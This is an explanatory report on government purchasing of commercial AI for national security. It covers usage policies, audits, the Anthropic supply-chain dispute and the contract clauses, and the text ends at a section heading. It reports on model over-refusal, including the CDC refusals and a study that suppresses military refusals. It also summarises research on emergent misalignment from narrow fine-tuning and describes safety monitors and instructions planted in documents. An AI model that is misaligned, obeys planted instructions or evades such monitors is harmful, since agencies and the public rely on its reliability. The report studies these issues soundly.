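# Government access to commercial AI for national security: terms of use, auditing, certification and exemptions

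## What governments buy, and what the dispute is about

Armed forces and intelligence agencies now run commercial AI models on classified networks. US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the reported uses. The companies that sell these models attach terms of use, and the dispute is about whether a government should accept such conditions at all and, if so, who should write them.

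One proposal, conditional access, would let an agency use a model within stated limits once independent examiners have audited and certified it. The opposing demand is an all-lawful-uses clause, a contract term that would let the government use the model for anything the law permits. Some versions of that demand also call for a model tuned or built for the agency, with no outside examination. The two positions came into conflict in February 2026, when the US Defense Department (which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) announced that it was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued over the designation, which is a finding that a supplier could be a route for sabotage or subversion and lets an agency exclude that supplier.

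### The model and the limits on it

Governments mostly buy foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models. A developer trains one by running it over enormous quantities of text and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, in small steps so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The finished weights are, for practical purposes, the product, because anyone with the weights file and enough computing power can run the model. The file contains no plain-language rules about what to refuse or how to weigh two conflicting reports. The model's behavior comes from all the numbers together, so even the developer can't fully determine how it reached an answer.

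Further training adjusts a finished model's weights using a smaller, chosen set of examples. A developer can use it, for example, to make a model better at a particular language or less likely to refuse questions about weapons. An agency may therefore buy the standard public model, a tuned model that the developer has adjusted for government users, or a custom-built model available to no other customer.

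The Defense Department also needs AI systems that it can modify and upgrade, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026). It wants models that can work as agents, too, using tools such as a search engine or a command line to carry out a string of tasks without an instruction for each. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the department wanted help with this kind of agentic work when it gave four companies contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025.

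Models make mistakes, and they sometimes diverge from the goals of the people who trained them. In Anthropic's case against the department, the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), described three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, and the effect of that training travels inside the weights wherever the file goes. Around the model sit technical safeguards, which detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful as it happens and in some instances intervene. The usage policy is a list of things the customer agrees not to do. (People often count refusal training among the safeguards as well. The court kept the two apart.)

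Safeguards are weaker on a government network. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has a limited monitor that records risk scores for prompts but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy for defense work was also looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the two limits at the center of the later dispute. The district court called this policy "a purely contractual limit." Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see what the department does with the model.

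A refusal comes from the model's training or safeguards, and the user notices it at once, as staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did in 2025 when the standard commercial model turned down some of their prompts. But a customer who breaks the usage policy sees no sign of it on the screen.

### Inside a classified network

A classified network is a set of computers that the government keeps apart from the public internet because it judges that the information on them could damage national security if it got out. People need a security clearance and a work reason to use one. Suppliers need vetting too. After 18 months, Anthropic got its Top Secret facility clearance, which lets a company support classified projects.

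According to evidence that the government did not rebut in the district court, a deployed Claude model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot read the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. An upgrade requires training a new model and replacing the old one entirely, and the department and its cloud providers test each replacement before anyone uses it in operations.

Other outsiders see even less, and journalists and academics cannot try the system. Overseers inside government will also struggle, according to a book by the law professor Ashley Deeks that Patel (2025) describes in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*. Government lawyers will find it hard to trace the data behind a system, especially when a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may never learn that an AI tool produced a key intelligence report, and so may not know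 there is anything to investigate.

Agencies have good reason to keep much of this secret, since a published list of what a model misses would show the people it is meant to catch how to evade it. But Congress has required agencies to review certain secret surveillance-court decisions for release, and Patel takes the redacted opinions that followed as a sign that the government could disclose more about its AI than people commonly assume.

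### One model, four acts

Evaluation, audit, certification and authorization to operate are different acts, and people readily take one for another. Imagine a model that reads foreign shipping reports and drafts summaries for intelligence analysts. (The figures below are invented.)

The agency's testers begin with an evaluation. They give the model 1,000 old reports whose correct reading they already know, and compare its summaries with those of human analysts and of the model it would replace. It gets the main point right in 960. Most of the 40 failures come from one language, in which it tends to drop the word "not". The agency has learned only about the model's behavior on reports like these. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures, characterizes or analyzes properties of AI systems and the organizations operating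 them. An evaluation doesn't need a pass mark, and anyone can do one, including the developer.

In an audit, a cleared team from outside both the company and the agency reads the training records and test logs and interviews staff. It discovers that 300 of the 1,000 test reports were also in the training data, so the score of 960 overstates the model's performance, and that the developer changed the weights after the test. Asking the model more questions might never have revealed either fact. Brundage and colleagues describe an audit as a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims. For the most capable models, they want independent third parties to conduct the audit, with deep access to non-public information. They also warn against "abstraction error", which here would mean trusting the whole organization because one component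 did well in isolation.

Claims of independence need scrutiny. The district court noted that the department and its cloud providers carry out "independent evaluations" of each Claude model. These evaluations are independent of Anthropic, but the department is testing models it wants to use.

Certification requires an existing standard. *Conformity assessment*, a page from the international standards organization ISO, defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. Suppose a standard for summarizing systems requires a model to preserve negation in 99 percent of cases in every language it covers. An independent body compares the evidence with that requirement and either refuses a certificate or issues one that excludes the language in which the model falls short. The certificate is only as good as the requirements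 behind it. It applies only to the version the body examined, and it doesn't show that the same model is fit to choose which ship an officer should board.

A senior official at the agency grants the authorization to operate. The glossary entry *authorization to operate*, from the US standards body NIST, defines this as a decision to let a system run and explicitly accept the risk to the agency, individuals and the nation, based on an agreed set of security and privacy controls. The official responsible for the shipping model may know about the missing "not" and still authorize the model because analysts will read the original report before anyone acts on it. She may also reject a certified model because the server it would run on is badly secured. Her authorization does not establish that the model is accurate, and the definition does not require an audit or a certificate.

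Even careful documents use these terms loosely. In June 2025 the government authorized Claude under FedRAMP, the federal program for cloud services, at levels that the district court described as the highest "cloud security certification" for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. This kind of approval concerns the security of a cloud service and does not measure how well the model reads a shipping report.

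### Two meanings of "black box"

Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, explained why it designated Anthropic in a memorandum of March 2, 2026. He warned, in a passage quoted by the district court, of "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might hide biases or backdoors. He objected both to the model's opacity, since nobody can fully read its reasoning from its workings, and to the company that controls it. Two of the three appeal judges showed sympathy for the worry about opacity. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

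The government conceded in the district court that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model, so opacity does not distinguish Anthropic from other developers. The remaining issue is Anthropic's control over the model, which is a matter of degree. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, but the appeals court found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory push updates, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The court's reasoning has some merit, because whoever sets a model's weights influences every later answer, even without seeing any of them.

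Critics of the agencies use the same phrase for a closed deployment, a system whose training, tests and use outside examiners cannot see. Deeks (2025), in *The Double Black Box*, the book that Patel reviewed, joins the two meanings: AI that is hard to understand deepens the existing opacity of national security decisions. In a podcast about the book, Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja (2025), in *The Double Black Box*, describe an outer box of secrecy with the inscrutable AI inside it. (Auditors have a narrower use again. With "black-box access" an examiner can put questions to a model but cannot inspect its weights.)

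The model's inner workings and the agency's use of it are both hidden, and revealing one does not reveal the other. If the agency had its own copy of the shipping model's weights, with no usage policy and no supplier engineers involved, it would control the system completely but still could not tell why the model dropped a word. Outsiders would know less than before, because the supplier was one of the few parties outside the government with any knowledge of the system. If the tests, the list of uses and the error log were published instead, the public could judge whether the agency had behaved sensibly, but the reason for the dropped word would still be unknown. Even a perfect method of reading a model's reasoning would help only the people whom the agency allows to examine the model.

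Suppliers can make both problems worse. Patel quotes Deeks's warning that companies might be careless or untruthful about their training data, misrepresent how reliable their systems are, or resist sharing data and algorithms with the government. The Pentagon therefore has a fair complaint about supplier secrecy, but an all-lawful-uses clause does little to address it, because the clause permits more uses of a model without adding to the department's knowledge of it. Rinehart (2026), in *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War*, considers the department's underlying concerns legitimate but argues that it treated contractual freedom as a substitute for technical understanding. He thinks it passed up joint research and evaluation with the company that would have built some of that understanding.

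### Who should set the conditions

The government's case rests on accountability, because voters can remove a president but do not elect an AI company's board. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief for the government in the appeal, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the people most accountable to the public should define the terms of war. It adds that a vendor's ability to withhold, alter or condition access creates an operational risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage. The second point is harder to answer, because a commander who plans around a tool has to know it will be there, and a company's good intentions today do not bind its next management. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post that MeriTalk reported that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". On this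 view, the law still limits what the military does, but a supplier should not add limits of its own.

Developers reply that they are not asking for command. They argue that they know where their models fail because they built and tested them, and that a seller may decline to supply a product for a job it cannot do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department in January 2026 that the company's proposed limits came from its understanding of how its models behave, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. This argument is strong for autonomous weapons, where the question is largely whether the model is reliable enough, but weaker for mass surveillance. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended, but it also objected that mass surveillance violates fundamental rights and that existing law was not written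 for what AI makes possible. Engineers have no special authority on those last two points. A company may refuse a sale whether or not it has relevant expertise, and the district court took it as undisputed that the department is just as free to choose its vendor.

Others want someone other than the company or the agency to write the rules. Deeks proposes a statute that would restrict high-risk national security AI and require reports to Congress, and she suggests an expert oversight board. Patel calls independent oversight with access to classified information critical. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audit requirements in procurement, with particularly strong requirements for fields such as defense. The reasoning is that both the company and the agency want the sale to go through, and that so far, as Deeks observes, only the executive branch has imposed substantive rules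 on its own security AI. A statute would also have to settle how far security agencies are exempt from ordinary safety law.

Oversight faces practical obstacles. Existing duties to notify Congress are designed for distinct events, such as a covert action, but a command-and-control model may run continuously. Patel also asks whether legislators and their staffs could understand the information they received. Deeks expects little interest in oversight while both parties see AI as the key to beating China. Outside review also takes time, and a government at war can reasonably count that delay as a drawback.

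Patel doubted in 2025 that AI companies would restrain the agencies at all, given how hard the companies were pushing for military adoption. Within a year, one company had refused the department's terms. The department then reached agreements with eight others for its classified systems, so the refusal seems so far to have had more effect on which companies supply the department than on the policy.

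### Main dates

- June 2024: Anthropic stated that it was the first AI company to deploy frontier models, the most capable kind, on classified US government networks.
- July 2025: The Defense Department awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.
- January 9, 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts within 180 days.
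- February 27, 2026: President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation.
- May 1, 2026: By this date, Harris and Cho report, the department had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems.
- August 27 and September 25, 2026: The district court in California struck down a designation under one statute. The federal appeals court in Washington then upheld a designation under another, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.
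- November 18, 2026: The government urged the full appeals court not to rehear the case, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the court had still not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely.

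## Choosing a standard, a tuned or a custom-built model

The control a supplier keeps over a government's AI depends largely on what the agency buys and where the model runs. An agency can choose a standard, tuned or custom-built model, or it can run an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download, on its own machines. The table shows the usual arrangement for each, with Claude Gov as the example of a tuned model.

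| Option | Who holds the weights | Who can see prompts | Who can change the model or switch it off | What an outsider could examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model on a commercial service | The supplier and its cloud partners | The agency, and the supplier's safeguards | The supplier | The same model, by buying access |
| Tuned model on a classified network (Claude Gov) | The supplier, with a copy on a partner's platform | The agency, but not the supplier | The agency can remove it; the supplier can only offer a new version | The public version, but not the tuned one |
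| Custom-built model | Whoever the contract names | Usually the agency alone | Whoever the contract names | Nothing, unless the agency agrees |
| Open-weight model that the agency runs | The agency, and anyone else who downloads the file | The agency | The agency | The published weights, but not the agency's changes |

Open-weight models do well on every criterion. No company can withdraw the model file, and the model can run on a ship without a cloud connection. Outsiders can study the original model, though not a copy that the agency tunes in private. But the agency also takes on the testing and safeguards that a supplier would otherwise provide. Nvidia, one of the eight companies with agreements covering the department's classified systems, has released open models, although SiliconANGLE (2026) found it unclear which products the agreements cover.

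A custom-built model would let an agency choose the training data, which would address the complaint that suppliers won't reveal theirs. It would also be expensive, and only one customer would be using it and finding its faults. Companies use the word "custom" loosely. OpenAI's program for government promised custom models for national security, according to The Washington Times. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Defense Department committed just under $2 million of a possible $200 million when it awarded the company its contract. Because $2 million would cover only a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model from scratch, the product is much more likely to be a tuned model.

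### The case for tuning

Commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025, which illustrates the main drawback of a standard model. The court record doesn't describe the prompts, but a model trained to respond cautiously when a stranger asks about dangerous pathogens will probably do the same when an epidemiologist asks, because it can't reliably tell them apart.

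Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission, according to the undisputed facts set out by the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The company described this work as prompt, though in later correspondence with the Defense Department, which began in December 2025, it still called the issue "almost resolved." Government lawyers cited the incident repeatedly in the supply-chain case, but the district court found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought the limits malicious or negligent, or was unhappy with the fix. The incident is therefore poor evidence of bad faith by Anthropic, but it shows that safeguards designed for the public can get in the way of officials' legitimate work.

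Armed forces encounter more refusals, since violence and weapons are part of their ordinary work. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, measured how often 31 public models and three military ones refused or deflected military questions. They then suppressed refusals in a small open-weight model already tuned for military use. Its answer rate rose by 66.5 percentage points, while its performance on other military tasks fell by about 2 percent on average. They favor deeper specialization, starting earlier in training, with the aim of zero refusals.

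Those numbers may understate how much performance tuning sacrifices, because an answer rate counts wrong answers along with right ones, and a small average loss can hide a large one on a single task. Zero refusals is also a doubtful goal. A model that reads captured documents will sometimes encounter text that an enemy planted to make it leak or delete files, and its users will want it to refuse those instructions.

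### Claude Gov and OpenAI's classified service

Claude Gov is Anthropic's version of Claude for customers with needs like these. The Defense Department began using it in March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In August 2025 the company and the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, announced an agreement to offer it to all three branches of government. The district court called the models specially tailored but did not explain how their training differs from the public version's. Anthropic gave evidence that it had received only positive feedback on performance, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth credited Claude with "exquisite capabilities" three days before he announced the designation.

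Anthropic's only role in a classified deployment is to provide the model to the department or to a prime contractor. After that, it can influence the deployment only through the next version. The government argued that testers might miss an unapproved change in a new model. The district court answered that the department had offered no evidence that its existing tests would miss one, and that the department controls when a new version goes into service. The department had also searched its existing Anthropic software for malicious or unintended intrusions and did not claim to have found any.

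OpenAI says it kept considerably more control. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a service that runs only in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" that OpenAI operates itself. The stack includes classifiers, programs that sort a model's inputs and outputs and can flag or block forbidden ones. OpenAI can update these classifiers, and its security-cleared engineers and safety researchers stay involved. The company says it is not supplying models with their guardrails off or putting them on edge devices, meaning machines such as drones that run a model on board. It argues that this arrangement lets it verify that the department respects its limits, whereas other developers reduced their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies.

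If that account is accurate, the department let OpenAI keep a kind of ongoing control that it had wrongly attributed to Anthropic. A supplier that can update a classifier can make a working system start refusing requests overnight, but it also has some chance of noticing misuse. Anthropic could do neither under its own arrangement. Whether the supplier keeps this access affects control more than whether the model is standard or tuned, and an agency could in principle run either kind of model with or without it.

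### What the Pentagon's contracts require

The most detailed public evidence about the 2025 contracts comes from The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The outlet sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The four suppliers, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, were to compete for task orders, the individual jobs under a larger agreement, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). (The department had announced OpenAI's award a month before the others.)

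Much of the paperwork describes a research partnership. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting" and to provide access to their best models. The department may give them test datasets drawn from military work, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies brief the department on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, comment on its strategy, and join tabletop exercises that simulate crises. Google also agreed to lead seminars on responsible AI and report on how adversaries use the technology.

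All four contracts anticipate "iterative refinement" of frontier models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, so tuning was planned from the start. Tuning also gives the exchange of information a practical purpose, because a developer needs to know something about military work to adapt a model to it.

The companies must also forecast the risks of their own future products. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that the public needs independent assessment. She has a point, but the department should still ask the companies, because they know most about the next generation of models. The forecasts become a problem if nobody checks them. DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon's AI office whether and how it had vetted the four companies' models before the awards,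 and did not get a full answer.

Later versions of the contracts require the companies to deliver more items, but the government redacted the descriptions. OpenAI's contract for classified networks, dated February 27, 2026, provides for company engineers who can work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. The government completely blacked out a section headed "System Oversight," so the public cannot compare the contract with OpenAI's own description of its controls. The Intercept found no such section in the xAI and Google papers, but it was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, which may include one.

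The wording about refusals is in another document, an expanded version of OpenAI's prototype contract labeled P00003, which The Intercept reported on in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). The contract includes testing, evaluating and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets." It defines these models as ones "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates." It does not describe the problem sets, give a number for "minimal," or list the requests that the models should stop refusing.

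Whether OpenAI ever accepted this language is in dispute. A separate document that both sides signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that the company agreed that day to an expanded P00003. OpenAI says that the released text was an earlier draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the department removed it. The outlet had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. The Justice Department lawyer handling the case first confirmed that this was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and said days later that it was not the final document. A Pentagon spokesman said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI." The February 27 contract has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government redacted all the text under it.

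These papers are good evidence of what the department wanted in early 2026, but not of what it got. Khlaaf told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably means few or no safeguards. That may be right, but the clause covers only refusals, and a model that rarely refuses could still be used with classifiers that block certain requests. OpenAI could therefore, in principle, supply a minimal-refusal model and still keep its public promises.

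A better clause would replace "minimal refusal rates" with a measurable target. If, to use invented numbers, the shipping model from the earlier example refused to summarize 60 of 500 genuine reports because they mention missile parts, the contract could require the supplier to bring that figure below five. It could also list requests that the model must go on refusing, such as instructions hidden inside a report. Both sides could then measure whether the tuning had worked, and they would have an agreed list to start from in a later dispute over a refusal.

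### Side effects of further training

Tuning adjusts weights that the model also uses for other work, so training for one purpose can change behavior elsewhere. In the best-known demonstration, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on a narrow set of examples of computer code with security flaws. As *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarizes the result, such training can make a model broadly misaligned on open-ended questions unrelated to code, about power, harm and social views. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

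A model with emergent misalignment may still refuse a direct request for something harmful while giving worse answers to ordinary questions. An agency that counted only refusals before and after tuning could miss the change.

Later researchers have produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models trained in each of these fields, using 168 prompts on other subjects and collecting eight answers to each. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8 percent of the time, the sports model 27.3 percent and the finance model 34.5 percent. Researchers use these models to study the effect, so the figures don't show how often ordinary tuning goes wrong.

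Replications across many models have been less alarming. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the result in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models from four families, with more than a million responses in all. Only two of the 12 showed the effect consistently when the researchers repeated training from different random starting points. An earlier study by Dickson put the rate in open models well under 1 percent, though still about ten times the rate before training, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

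Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rates depend on a small set of questions, the judge that grades the answers and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. Common tests can also count a model as misaligned when it has only become less capable. The paper's benchmark tracks eight kinds of bad behavior separately. Results from eight open-weight models and 13 training datasets showed that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in quite different ways. This would matter to an agency, because a model that has started to flatter its users might have the same score as one that has started to recommend violence.

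Schreiber and Goldstein regard the effect as an avoidable product of overtraining. In their medical experiments, stopping the training early prevented the spread of untruthfulness in 67 percent of cases. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules for one narrow task and found no strong run that stayed better aligned while fitting the training examples equally well. Both findings can be true, because a developer who stops early may have to accept a model that has learned its new job less thoroughly. An agency that demands near-zero refusals gives the developer a reason to train longer.

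A custom-built model might have the same problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that Tice and colleagues compared four mixtures of data for a model's original training. All the resulting models showed emergent misalignment after narrow further training, including the one that was best behaved beforehand.

It is hard to say how far these findings apply to Claude Gov or to models that other suppliers tune for the military. The experiments mostly used flawed examples, such as insecure code and dangerous advice, whereas a supplier tuning a model for intelligence work would presumably use correct answers to sensitive questions. A professional team would also mix in other data and test the model during training. But Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, and governments buy some of the largest. The 2 percent loss that FitzGerald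 and colleagues reported doesn't settle the question, because they measured performance on military tasks, not behavior on unrelated questions.

The research is a good reason to test the whole model again after tuning, including on subjects the tuning didn't cover. Testers of the shipping model, for example, would ask the new version for routine staff advice as well as summaries of cargo reports. The research is not good evidence that government models are misaligned. Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's internal activity before tuning could help predict which answers would get worse afterwards. If this holds for bigger systems, testers who can see that activity could use it to choose their questions, but an agency that rents a model usually can't see it.

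### One supplier or several

Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic, thinks the Pentagon's real mistake was to rely on a single model. He told reporters in September 2026 that this would have been a mistake even without the quarrel with Anthropic, because the leading model changes every month and the only supplier might have fallen behind. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also reported him as saying that people using the replacements on Maven, a military system from the contractor Palantir, liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both.

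The user reports come secondhand from an official who was a party to the dispute, and they compare newer products with one the department was phasing out. His general argument doesn't depend on them. The department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products on March 5 and allowed 180 days. By September 10, according to Michael, about 90 percent of the classified work had moved. Court orders that temporarily blocked part of the government's action may have caused some of the delay. Even so, a customer with a deadline and several suppliers eager to take over needed more than six months to leave one supplier, and it would have been in serious difficulty if the model had failed suddenly.

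*Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, lists the department's current agreements with SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some of these companies are mainly valuable to the department for their computers or cloud services, so the agreements don't give it eight interchangeable models. Models from different developers may also have learned from much of the same public text, so if two of them agree on what a shipping report means, the second answer may add less confirmation than it seems to.

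Each additional model adds work for testers, who have to examine it separately, and for staff, who have to learn that a prompt that works in one model may fail in another. If the suppliers tune their models for the military, the agency also has to check each one for side effects and repeat the checks for every new version. For a small agency with few testers, two models it understands well may be safer than five it has barely examined. The Defense Department is large enough to manage a wider variety.

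The surrounding system can matter as much as the choice of model. Gizmodo reported that GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work, already offered tailored versions of xAI's and Google's tools before ChatGPT was added. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The official complained that users couldn't build agents on the platform or connect the AI to their inboxes, and adding another supplier would not change that.

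Having several suppliers also gives the government more bargaining power over terms of use. According to the undisputed account before the district court, Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders on February 24, 2026, that their concerns were "understandable" but that the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. A company with no rivals can insist on its usage policy, but when several comparable models are available, the department can choose the supplier with the fewest restrictions. A limit that only one supplier insists on therefore restrains the military only while it uses that supplier.

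## Writing the terms of use

The contract has to state what an agency may do with whichever AI model it chooses. In an AI strategy memorandum dated January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the Defense Department, called the Department of War (2026) in the memorandum, must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

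Hegseth did not define "lawful" or say whether the department's own policies count as law. He also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute, and he told the department's AI office to bring existing AI policy into line with his memorandum. An all-lawful-uses clause would therefore not stop the department from dropping a limit that exists only in its own policy.

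There is a practical case for the clause. Hegseth wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and a department that changes models so often can't easily teach its staff a new list of forbidden uses each time. Military lawyers already know the law, and elected legislators can change it. Hegseth also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment" (the chance that a model doesn't behave quite as its developers intended). Anyone who agrees will see little reason to let a developer's doubts delay a lawful use.

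The drawback is that the agency's own lawyers decide, at least at first, what the limit means. Other wordings give the supplier more say, as the table shows.

| How the limit is written | Who interprets it first | Who could detect a breach | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-lawful-uses clause | The agency's lawyers | Agency staff, inspectors general and congressional committees | Discipline, a court order or a new law; the supplier has a complaint only if the use was illegal |
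| Named prohibition | The agency and the supplier, each with its own reading | Agency staff; the supplier only if it can see some of the use | The supplier can bring a contract claim or try to end the contract |
| Clause that restates existing law | The agency's lawyers | Agency staff and overseers; the supplier only if it can see some of the use | The supplier can bring a contract claim, but has to show that the use broke the law |
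| Exception that the supplier approves case by case | The supplier | The supplier sees each request, but not the uses for which nobody asks | The supplier can refuse, or treat an unapproved use as a breach |
| Limit built into the model or its safeguards | The developer, when it trains the model or sets a filter | The user sees a refusal; whoever reads the logs can see attempts to get around it | The system withholds the answer, and the agency can ask for a change |

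A right to bring a contract claim may not help a supplier much, because the standard terms for federal purchases of commercial products require the supplier to keep performing while a board or court decides the dispute. The prototype agreements that the department often uses for AI can depart from those terms.

### What the suppliers agreed to

In fall 2025 Anthropic and the department began discussing a deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the department told the company it must remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

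In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) stressed how much military work Claude already does, so he was not objecting to defense work in general. He said frontier models were "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" (quoted in DW, 2026). Anthropic rejected the department's last proposed wording because, according to a company statement quoted in Fortune (2026), it "made virtually no progress" on limiting either use.

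OpenAI accepted an all-lawful-uses clause, added conditions to it, and published excerpts from the contract. It announced three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions of the kind a "social credit" system makes. The published wording is narrower. It bars the department from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control," and it limits other high-stakes decisions only where those authorities require a human to approve them.

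This mostly restates existing law and policy. It still gives OpenAI something that a bare all-lawful-uses clause would not, because breaking the law would also breach the contract. OpenAI also claims that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today, so the department could not loosen its obligations by changing those rules. That would be a further gain, but in the published excerpts only the weapons directive is cited by the date of a specific version. A government lawyer could argue that "applicable law" and "Department policy" mean whatever is in force at the time.

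The surveillance terms changed within days. The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for monitoring under some constraint. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, quoted in TechRadar, conceded that it "left legitimate questions unanswered," especially about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance. On March 2 OpenAI announced an amendment barring the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons, a legal term that covers citizens and permanent residents. The ban includes "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" with personal data that the government has bought. A day later Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the two sides had not yet formally signed the new language.

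The amendment does more than restate existing law, because it covers data that an agency may be free to buy. Its weak points are the words "intentionally" and "deliberate," which may not protect Americans whose records turn up in a search aimed at foreigners. It also begins with "Consistent with applicable laws," which the government could read as limiting the ban to what the law already forbids. OpenAI says the department also promised to keep the service away from its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, unless the two sides sign a new agreement. That promise does not appear in the contract language the company published.

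To keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons, OpenAI relies heavily on offering them only through the cloud, arguing that such weapons need a model on the device itself. This would rule out using the models in a drone that must keep working after losing its radio link. It would not, by itself, stop someone from having a model in a data center choose targets and send the coordinates to a connected weapon. OpenAI's classifiers and engineers would have to detect that use.

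Google's terms are known only from press reports. In April 2026, Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* confirmed through an unnamed source that Google had agreed to "all lawful use" of its model, Gemini, in classified settings. The details come from The Information. The agreement gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making," as quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, and requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. In a statement published by 9to5Google, Google said it remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called this sort of wording "aspirational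 language with no legal restrictions," according to Axios.

If the reports are accurate, Google's agreement to change its filters when asked matters more than its lack of a veto over operations. A supplier without a veto could still deliver a model that refuses certain requests, but Google may have given up this technical limit along with the contractual one.

### The purchasing agency's standard clause

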